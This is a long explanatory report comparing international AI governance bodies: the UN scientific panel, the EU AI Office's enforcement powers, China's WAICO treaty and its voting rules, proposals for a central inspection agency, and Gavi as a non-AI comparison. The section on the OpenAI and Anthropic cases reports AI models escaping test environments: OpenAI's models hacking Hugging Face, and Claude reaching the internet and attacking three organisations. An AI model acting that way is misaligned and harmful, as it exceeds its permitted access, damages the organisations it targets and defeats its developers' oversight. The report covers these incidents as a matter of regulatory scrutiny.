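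In the preliminary report, the members wrote that existing forums where governments, scientists and AI developers talk, including the safety institutes' network and GPAI (which they misnamed the "general purpose AI partnership"), are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a permanent forum. The members may well have reached this view by themselves, but it comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation whose officials served as their rapporteurs.

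### Speed, breadth, money and use

Once they had started, the UN panel's members worked as fast as Bengio's other team, which writes the Safety Report. They published four months after their first meeting, while the interim Safety Report of 2024 took about six. The delay came earlier, because governments took 17 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to appointing the members, whereas Britain could commission the Safety Report alone and begin at once. The UN report's bibliography shows signs of haste, with several studies listed twice, probably because groups drafted in parallel. The Safety Report has also been quicker to update. The UN panel's next full report will come ten months after the preliminary one, and its members will have to use thematic briefs to cover anything important that happens in between.

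The UN panel covers far more subjects than the Safety Report. The Safety Report deals with general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, while the UN report also covers farming, schools, labour markets, culture and human rights. The UN report is about 35 pages long, so it only summarises most subjects. The panel's membership is also wider. Eight of its 40 members are African, whereas the Safety Report's advisers represent only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and do not represent most of the world's governments.

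Both panels depend on very few funders. The UK government could end the Safety Report's secretariat if its priorities changed. Three governments and a foundation have funded the UN panel, and none is obliged to give again. Neither panel seems to have the guaranteed five-year budget that Wyckoff recommended after observing GPAI. The UN panel can at least borrow staff from the UN, though the UN is short of money itself.

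There is little evidence that governments use either panel's work. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) page republishes the first full Safety Report and lists the Australians who contributed. This shows that the Australian government distributes the report, but not that anyone acted on it. The clearest documented user of the Safety Report is the UN panel. When Britain asked how the UN panel would avoid duplicating the report, Ressa replied that the members had "relied upon" its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The members also cite it as a source for the "evidence dilemma".

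The two panels therefore cannot serve as independent checks on each other. Besides Bengio, they share Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who is India's adviser to the Safety Report and a member of the UN panel. Gill coordinates the UN panel's staff and represents the UN among the Safety Report's advisers. If both panels reach the same conclusion about a risk, a government should give that agreement less weight than it would if the panels were independent.

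Delegates in Geneva discussed the UN report's findings, and many had praised the panel in June, before they had read the report. Neither fact shows that a government changed a law or a budget, and five months is too short a time to expect that. Governments will have to negotiate written common understandings for the 2027 review, and it will then be possible to check how much of the panel's work they used.

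## The European Union's AI Office and the bodies around it

In the European Union, a warning from scientists about a risk from AI can start a case that ends with a fine or with a company withdrawing its model, whereas nobody has to respond when the UN panel warns governments. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to decide such cases. The Commission acts through its AI Office. The Act surrounds this office with a board of governments, a panel of scientists, a forum of companies and civil society groups, and the national authorities. Together they form a blended body with a stronger centre than any other international AI body.

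### The office and its partners

The AI Office is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into products such as chatbots. (EU documents often shorten this to "GPAI models", which have nothing to do with the Global Partnership on AI.)

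Each member state appoints one representative to the European Artificial Intelligence Board for three years, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*. One of the representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office has no vote there, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 66* requires the Board to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states. On a few questions, such as whether an industry code of practice covers the Act's obligations, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, though it can still decide otherwise.

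Governments have more control over the Commission's detailed rules. A separate committee of their officials, the Artificial Intelligence Committee, votes on the drafts, and a large enough majority can block one.

The scientific panel has up to 60 experts. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses them from applicants and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Experts can't work for an AI provider, whereas the UN panel admits company employees. The Commission publishes their declarations of interests and pays them for the tasks it gives them.

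The panel is less independent of the Commission than of companies. The Commission appoints the panel's chair on the recommendation of the panel's members. The AI Office and the Commission's research service run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to its rules of procedure. But the members can start preparing a warning about a model without the Commission's permission.

The advisory forum is the multi-stakeholder part of the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Two EU agencies and three European standards organisations have permanent seats. The forum gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them but, unlike the panel, has no power to send a warning.

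National authorities supervise most AI systems, but not the general-purpose models underneath them. If they suspect a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the rules, they can ask the office to act. The office then has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it won't. National authorities can also ask the scientific panel for help, but the AI Office judges whether each request is necessary.

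| Body | Who appoints it? | What may it decide? | Is its word binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission | Whether to pursue a case about a general-purpose model and what to demand | Yes, when it acts with the Commission's legal powers |
| AI Board | Each member state names one member | Its own procedures and its opinions | No |
| Scientific panel | The Commission | Whether to send an alert | No, but the AI Office has to assess an alert |
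| Advisory forum | The Commission, apart from five permanent members | Its opinions | No |
| National authorities | Each member state | Cases about most AI systems in their own country | Yes, in their own country |

### From an alert to a fine

Members of the scientific panel can propose a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office, for example if they believe that a widely used model gives criminals serious help with cyberattacks. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, a class with stricter obligations. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company. A majority of the panel must support it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are full.

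The AI Office then has two weeks from the time the alert is complete to decide whether to act or close it, and it can ask for more information before the two weeks start. It must inform the Board before taking any measure but doesn't need the Board's consent. The regulation doesn't oblige the office to tell the Board or the public about an alert it closes. This is a weakness, because outsiders could not judge whether the office had good reasons for closing it.

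If the office takes up the alert, it would normally begin by asking the company for documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when its experts need information for their work, if one-third of its members agree. The office can refuse.

If documents are not enough, the office can test the model itself after consulting the Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives a qualified alert as a particular reason for doing so. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to run the tests.

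The Commission can demand far wider access than a customer gets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that host the model. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

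Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to take measures to reduce a systemic risk from its AI model if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these legally binding and end the case.

A company that ignores one of these requests risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or through negligence.

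Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Because a dangerous model could spread long before a full case ends, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law.

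### The state of the system in December 2026

The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Its procedural rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Board is the oldest of the advisory bodies, and the European Commission dates its first meeting to September 2024. The Commission adopted the rules for the scientific panel in March 2025 but appointed its 60 members only on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026). The forum first met on 19 June 2026 and has 179 members. FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency and one of the five permanent members, reports that the Commission chose the other 174 from more than 700 applicants. A forum of this size can represent many interests but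 will probably have to do most of its work in smaller groups.

The national authorities, which depend on 27 governments, are the least ready, while the Commission's supervision of models began on time. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cite delays in setting up the authorities and in writing technical standards. Lawmakers therefore postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

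The same law expanded the AI Office's role, giving it sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. The Office also now supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

For the AI systems it supervises, the office can inspect business premises, with help from national police if a company resists, and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. For a model on its own, the Commission relies instead on requests for information and access. The inspection powers apply only within the EU, which limits their use against companies that do most of their research in the United States.

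The clearest reason to doubt that the office can do all this is staffing. The amended Act requires it to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so neither a number of posts nor a sum of money is guaranteed. The preamble adds that the office needs enough permanent staff with technical expertise. These additions suggest that lawmakers may have thought the office had too few people. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but fines go into the EU's general budget.

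### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The first big test of these powers concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

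On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and its position was the same on 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026) covered the story in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

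It is uncertain whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. If the companies win that argument, the Commission will have little power over the stage of development when both breaches occurred. The companies may also object that OpenAI disclosed its breach before the enforcement powers began.

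Bloomberg does not mention a qualified alert, and the Commission didn't need one to send its questions. The cases will therefore test the Commission's authority more than the usefulness of the scientists who advise it. They may also test whether the Commission will use that authority under pressure, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

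### The five questions

| Question | The EU system |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commission, through the AI Office, on general-purpose models; national authorities on most AI systems |
| Can a member be bound against its will? | Yes; the Act applies directly in every member state, including any that voted against it |
| Who directs the staff? | The Commission directs the AI Office, which also serves the Board and helps to run the panel's secretariat |
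| Who pays? | The EU budget; member states fund their own authorities and may have to pay for the panel's advice |
| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | Business and civil society have places on the advisory forum, but no vote on enforcement |

### What other bodies could copy

This design depends on powers that member states gave the EU long before the AI Act. A majority of governments, together with the European Parliament, can pass a law that binds the rest. National courts and police help carry it out, and the Court of Justice settles disputes.

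The EU also controls access to a large market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based. An American developer has to comply or stop selling in Europe. The UN panel and the network of AI safety institutes do not control access to any market. A new treaty organisation would not either, unless its members agreed to keep non-compliant models out of their own markets.

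The UN could adopt some of the EU's procedure without these powers. It could promise that a named official will answer any formal warning from its panel within two weeks, and it could improve on the EU's rules by publishing the answer. It could also let a majority of the panel issue such a warning, so that the panel would not have to wait for its most cautious members. If it informed governments without asking for their approval, as the EU does, it would avoid the vetoes that slow the IPCC. It could apply the EU's conflict-of-interest rules without enforcement power over companies, as long as it was willing to turn some applicants away.

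Safety institutes would find the AI Office's access to models harder to copy. They could use the Commission's list of access types as a template for agreements with developers, but a developer could refuse to sign. The AI Office, which belongs to the institutes' network, can now demand access to closed models for its own evaluations. Confidentiality rules would limit what it could tell other members about a particular model, but it could probably still share what it learned about testing methods.

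## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the argument for one central body

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the first treaty organisation that deals only with AI. It will be an independent body with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that, before the ceremony, no country had formally announced it would join.

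President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. WAICO's name and open membership suggest a larger ambition to be the single world organisation for AI. Scholars have argued for years over whether the world needs one, and they can now check parts of that argument against a real treaty.

### What the treaty provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, has gone through the treaty article by article. Under Article 2, WAICO's purposes are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, widen cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and deal jointly with AI's risks. Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian uses and lists its functions, which include aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards, helping countries build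 skills, and encouraging open-source software.

Unlike the AI bodies that produce reports, tests or rules, WAICO is supposed to run a platform that matches members who need AI with members who can supply it. Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion piece for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, argues that this is the reason to have WAICO as well as the UN. The UN brings 193 states together to agree on principles, but it does not distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and has offered 30 countries its MAZU system for weather warnings. These promises come from Beijing, not from WAICO, which has no budget yet.

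The treaty creates only two permanent organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council consists of all the member states, which have one vote each. It makes the decisions and elects a chairperson every year. Article 7 sets out how the Council votes, but much else, including the chairperson's powers, must wait for the Council's rules of procedure. As signed, WAICO is closer to a plain hierarchy than any other new AI body because it has no network of independent experts. Sytnik finds this odd in an organisation that intends to work on technical standards. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could add an expert panel later and make WAICO a blended body. Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one out of five for formalisation before the signing, but on paper it now has all five of the features they count.

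Members will pay annual contributions on a scale the Council sets. The scale will start from the classes the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, uses to divide its costs, and can take account of members' wealth. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. The Council must approve outside money, which must not distort WAICO's aims.

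These safeguards are weak. Sytnik points out that the treaty does not cap any donor's share of the budget, require a public register of gifts or set up a procedure for conflicts of interest. The UN panel names its donors, but WAICO would not have to. A company could pay for a large part of WAICO's work if enough governments agreed, though it would have no seat on the Council.

### How many votes carry a decision

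Under Article 7, the Council can take decisions only if at least two-thirds of all members attend the session. It decides by consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.3, so 20 governments make a quorum. If only 20 attend and all vote, two-thirds is 13.3, so 14 votes carry the proposal. If all 29 attend and vote, it needs 20 votes. The table also gives the figures for 38 members, the number that had signed by August, and for three, the minimum WAICO needs to begin.

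| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass, if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass, if everyone attends | Votes to block, if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives lower ones, writing that any 13 of the 29 could carry a decision and that one vote would be enough in an organisation of three. But 13 votes out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds, and one vote out of two is only half.

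His figures are right only if a member abstains and the abstention is not counted. Treaties often exclude abstentions. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, for example, defines members present and voting as those who cast a yes or no vote. If WAICO's Council reads the phrase this way and one of 20 governments abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes is 68%, and the proposal passes. If the organisation had three members and only two attended, one could decide alone if the other abstained. If 17 of 20 governments abstained, two could outvote one on behalf of an organisation of 29.

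That is an extreme case, and a third of the members can always prevent it. Ten of the 29 governments could block a proposal by voting against it, or by staying away and leaving the Council one short of a quorum. One or two governments cannot stop a decision, though they can in the IPCC and the merged GPAI, which have no fallback when consensus fails.

China has one vote, like every other member, so it cannot pass anything by itself. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the Secretariat in Shanghai and from the money and technology it can offer. Sytnik writes that equal votes do not mean equal roles in preparing decisions. She notes that the treaty calls for regional balance in choosing the chairperson and staff but does not require regions to take turns.

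An outvoted member's obligations are less clear. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but the functions he lists do not obviously support this, because they concern aligning, coordinating and building consensus. Members settle disputes through consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. A government could probably ignore a technical standard it had voted against, but it would owe its annual contribution even if it had lost the vote on the amount. It could leave with a year's notice, but would still have to pay what it owed.

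### Who has signed and who has ratified

The treaty takes effect after three states ratify it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that Russia's government had also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the treaty's official records. By early December no third state had announced a ratification. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the treaty's entry into force, and has probably confused the two.

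A threshold of three members lets WAICO start early. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and no country had ratified it when Magliveras wrote nearly two years later. But the low threshold gives early members a large say. WAICO's Council must adopt financial regulations and will presumably write its own rules of procedure, including any definition of "present and voting". If it did this with only three members, China and Russia could together outvote the third. Magliveras worries that WAICO might then amount to a bilateral arrangement, at least until others join.

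The original 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August China's foreign minister referred to 38 founding states, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China's foreign ministry says it wants WAICO to focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

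No G7 or EU country has signed. Sytnik reports that only seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have done so. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. The declaration from the BRICS leaders' meeting in Delhi in September welcomed Shanghai's yearly AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which China had founded just before the conference. Sytnik advises Russia on BRICS policy and wants WAICO to succeed, which makes her account of these absences more convincing.

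| Question | WAICO |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | A Council of all member states, with one vote each |
| Can a member be bound against its will? | Two-thirds of those voting can outvote it, but the treaty sets up no way to enforce a rule |
| Who directs the staff? | The Council is the governing body; its rules for the Secretariat do not exist yet |
| Who pays? | Members, through annual contributions, plus any donors the Council approves |
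| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | Nobody |

### One organisation or many

In 2020, the year GPAI began, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp published *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They used the history of other international regimes to examine the benefits and drawbacks of moving authority over AI from many institutions into one.

The first advantage of a central body is political weight. When several institutions share a field and none ranks above the others, their policies can clash for years. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Ozone and climate had separate treaties, and governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the ozone treaty until 2016. AI could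 produce a similar clash. WAICO's members have promised to encourage open-source AI, while a safety institute might conclude that a particular model was too dangerous to make available for download. No body has the authority to settle such a disagreement worldwide.

WAICO cannot provide that authority, because it has no power over countries that have not joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. Even if every country except the United States joined, WAICO could cover at most a quarter of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures.

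Cihon and colleagues also expect a central body to be more efficient. One secretariat costs less than several, and a small government with few diplomats can follow one organisation more easily than ten. GPAI's overlap with the OECD showed that duplication has real costs. But centralisation saves money only if other bodies close or merge, and WAICO replaces none. Its signatories already have a place in the UN's Global Dialogue. Brazil and Serbia also belong to GPAI, and Kenya to the safety institutes' network, so their officials now have another set of meetings to attend and another contribution to pay.

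A well-designed central body might also limit forum shopping, in which governments take a question to whichever body seems most likely to give the answer they want. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's specialist agency into trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for stricter patent rules. Forum shopping can also be useful, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge. In 1997 governments that wanted to ban landmines left deadlocked UN talks and negotiated their own treaty.

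China has gone further and created a new forum, WAICO, in which the United States has no vote. It did so two months before a UN Security Council meeting in September at which, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation. WAICO has given governments one more venue to choose from.

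### Slow, brittle or shallow

The first argument against a central body is that treaties can take too long to enter into force. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1997, but it did not take effect until 2005. If an AI treaty took as long, the systems it was written for would be out of use by the time it took effect.

WAICO weakens this objection a little. It went from proposal to signature in a year, less time than governments needed to set up the UN's scientific panel. It moved quickly because China did not need its main rivals to agree. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Its fast start in Shanghai is therefore a poor guide to how long the United States, China and the EU would take to draft a treaty together.

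A central body can also be brittle. It may fail to adapt when the technology changes, or a powerful member or industry may capture it, leaving governments with no alternative. If a field has several bodies, the others can continue when one fails. When GPAI ran into trouble, the OECD's expert network was already working on similar subjects and could absorb it. WAICO looks vulnerable to capture because it depends on its host and doesn't limit how much a single donor can give, but the damage would be limited because there are many other AI bodies.

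The remaining objection to a single central body is that it would have to trade strict rules against wide membership. If it demands a lot, many states will stay out, and if it demands little, they may join without changing what they do. The EU's AI Act sets strict rules, but for 27 countries that had already agreed to accept EU law. The UN's Global Dialogue includes nearly every state but cannot bind any of them.

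WAICO asks little of its members. Membership is open to every state, with no criteria, and the obligations are mostly financial, though the Council has to approve applications. Yet the G7, the EU states and India are all absent, so undemanding terms alone do not guarantee broad membership. According to Sytnik, India wants to represent the Global South itself and may join if WAICO shows that its members really influence its decisions. These governments care less about the terms than about who leads the organisation, so a founder who wants them to join would have to give up some control rather than soften the rules.

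Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They correctly expected fragmentation to continue for the time being.

### A treaty agency with inspectors

WAICO's treaty does not provide for inspecting AI developers, but several proposals for a central body would make inspection its main job. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, check that developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model.

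The argument for one central body rests on the scale of the danger. If a few very powerful systems could cause a worldwide disaster, one careless country could undo everyone else's precautions, and governments would want proof that their rivals were keeping the rules. Scientific reports and voluntary tests cannot provide that proof. The argument may still be right even though OpenAI had an interest in the proposal, which would leave smaller projects alone and put the largest developers, including OpenAI, under one authority instead of many.

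Critics reply that the nuclear comparison makes the idea look more workable than it is. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes. Large data centres are easier to find, so an agency might count chips and computing power instead. That would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a dangerous system.

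The political obstacles to an AI inspection agency are greater still. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and most countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five recognised nuclear powers did not accept the same obligation, and the system mainly checks that other countries do not build weapons. An AI agency would instead have to start with the United States and China, because their companies build the most capable models. The United States opposes any global governance of AI, so neither an inspection agency nor a more ambitious version of WAICO can reach the most important developers.

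In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a way around part of the problem. Their agency would certify countries rather than inspect companies, checking whether each government's rules and regulators met an agreed minimum standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could also withhold inputs such as advanced chips. Countries would therefore have a commercial reason to join, and their own officials would do the intrusive work.

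Like the EU, this design uses control over market access as leverage, but it spreads that control over many countries. It works only when members control enough of what others want. The 38 signatories of WAICO include China, with its enormous market, but not the main suppliers of the most advanced chips. A scheme led by the United States and its allies would have the chips, but China might see it as a way to keep China out and could build a rival scheme, leaving the world with two standards. The proposal would probably do the most good if both powers joined, but the problem would already be much easier if either were willing to.

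### Linked bodies

Without a central body, the alternative is to connect existing ones. Geith and colleagues (2025) count more than a hundred institutions in the regime complex for AI. Political scientists use "institution" for agreed rules as well as organisations, so far fewer may have an office and regular meetings.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings, 2025), Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff defend a distributed network of institutions over one central body. AI raises questions about safety testing, trade, human rights and technical standards, and experts in one of these subjects seldom understand all the others. Separate bodies can work at different speeds, and a dispute in one doesn't have to stop the others. Wyckoff's long career at the OECD gives him an interest in its standing, which a strong central body would threaten.

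Some of the bodies appear to have organised themselves without anyone in command. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD collects and publishes companies' reports under it. The UN's scientific panel relied on the International AI Safety Report instead of repeating its work. The safety institutes' guidance of July 2026 grew out of an American document that was already in use. In each case people built on earlier work because it saved them effort.

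These links have formed mostly among bodies that rich democracies started or host. Governments divide work more easily with those they already trust. Nobody has yet reported a similar link between WAICO and the safety institutes' network, although the treaty requires WAICO to cooperate with other organisations. Kenya belongs to both bodies and could carry methods from one to the other, but it would first have to gain more from the network than it has through its small recorded part in the joint tests.

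The main objection to linked bodies is that nobody has to deal with a problem that each institution considers someone else's, and no authority can assign it. For instance, no other body could require the safety institutes' network to follow up its last joint test. A loose arrangement also favours governments and companies with enough staff to follow a hundred institutions at once. Poorer countries would benefit most from having one central body to follow, which may be one reason WAICO appeals to them.

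### Centralisation without agreement

A UN vote in November 2026 gives a rough idea of what would happen in a central body that included every country. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, adopted a Russian resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews reports that Western governments objected especially to its passages on sharing technology and supporting development. Russia's deputy ambassador also mentioned a passage against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI.

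Excluding abstentions, 58% of the votes were in favour. WAICO's two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes from the same 136 governments, twelve more than the text received. Governments might vote differently in an organisation they had chosen to join. Still, if they cannot reach a two-thirds majority on a non-binding text, a universal agency with stricter rules seems a long way off.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO at the Shanghai conference, calling it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. He said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Magliveras expects that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its own discussions. He also imagines the UN's scientific panel drafting a legal instrument on AI, but the panel's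 mandate to avoid prescribing policy would rule that out. WAICO's ideas are more likely to reach the UN through the votes of WAICO's members. Even if all 38 signatories voted together, they would need the support of many other governments to win a majority in the General Assembly.

The United States is building its own group, Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chain security. By October 2026 it had 25 signatories, including the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. In September, Singapore was still considering an invitation to join WAICO. Kazakhstan was the only signatory that also belonged to WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Kazakhstan's AI minister had signed the American declaration in Washington three weeks before the WAICO ceremony in Shanghai. The country makes little of the technology it needs and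 wants to buy from both sides.

WAICO's treaty allows countries to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, but the United States may not. Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that countries in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. In September the warning was still a draft, with no procedure for expelling anyone. If the United States acted on it, governments would have to choose between the groups, which would then have fewer shared members to connect them.

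## Gavi and the Financial Action Task Force

The AI bodies are too young, or too poorly documented, for anyone to have measured how they change what governments do. Researchers have measured this for two older blended bodies outside AI. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for vaccines in poor countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short of them. Both have affected many countries for more than twenty years, so researchers can compare the countries they dealt with to those they didn't.

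### Gavi's board and its applicants

Governments, UN agencies and private funders set up Gavi in 2000, after vaccination rates in developing countries had stalled during the 1990s. A chief executive leads its professional secretariat in Geneva. Gavi's board includes donor and recipient governments, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation, vaccine manufacturers, civil society groups and independent individuals. Companies and civil society groups therefore help to govern Gavi, whereas they are only observers in the merged GPAI. This arrangement also puts manufacturers on the board of a large customer.

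Gavi supports only countries below an income limit, which was US$1,000 per person until 2011 and US$1,580 for 2018. A government applies for help with a particular vaccine or with its health services, and independent reviewers assess the request. The country must pay a set amount towards each dose, and its share grows as it gets richer. Once its income passes the limit, it has five years to take over the full cost. Governments can choose not to take part, but they must accept these terms to get the money.

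### What happened to vaccination and child deaths

The most thorough evaluation is *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019). It uses data from 1995 to 2016 to compare 51 countries that stayed eligible for Gavi's support with 37 lower-middle-income countries that were never eligible. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. For example, if vaccination coverage rose by 20 percentage points in the eligible countries and by 8 in the others, the estimated effect of Gavi's support would be 12 points.

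This removes any fixed differences between the groups, but it assumes that both would have followed the same trend without Gavi. Jaupart and colleagues checked the years before 2000 and found no significant difference in trend. They also counted every eligible country as treated, whether or not it received money in a given year, because well-run governments may be better at getting grants.

| Measure | Average in 1995–1999 | Estimated effect of Gavi | 95% confidence interval |
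|---|---|---|---|
| Children vaccinated against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (DPT) | 71% | +12.0 points | 6.6 to 17.5 |
| Children vaccinated against measles | 72% | +8.8 points | 3.6 to 14.0 |
| Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births | 66 | −6.2 | −10.5 to −2.0 |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 101 | −12.2 | −19.7 to −4.8 |

The vaccination results held up under most checks. Gavi had paid some governments according to how many children they reported vaccinating, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Jaupart and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with household surveys and still found gains of about 8 points for DPT and 11 for measles. They found no effect on HIV, malaria or tuberculosis, which Gavi did not target. But when they also controlled for schooling, urbanisation and political rights, the estimates fell to 6.8 points for DPT and 5.0 for measles.

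The evidence on deaths is less secure. When the comparison was limited to the richer eligible countries and the poorer ineligible ones, which are the most alike, the estimated fall in infant deaths shrank to about one per 1,000 births and the fall in under-five deaths to about five. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. That test covered only 30 countries, and Gavi may save more lives where more children are dying, but the headline figures could also include improvements that Gavi did not cause.

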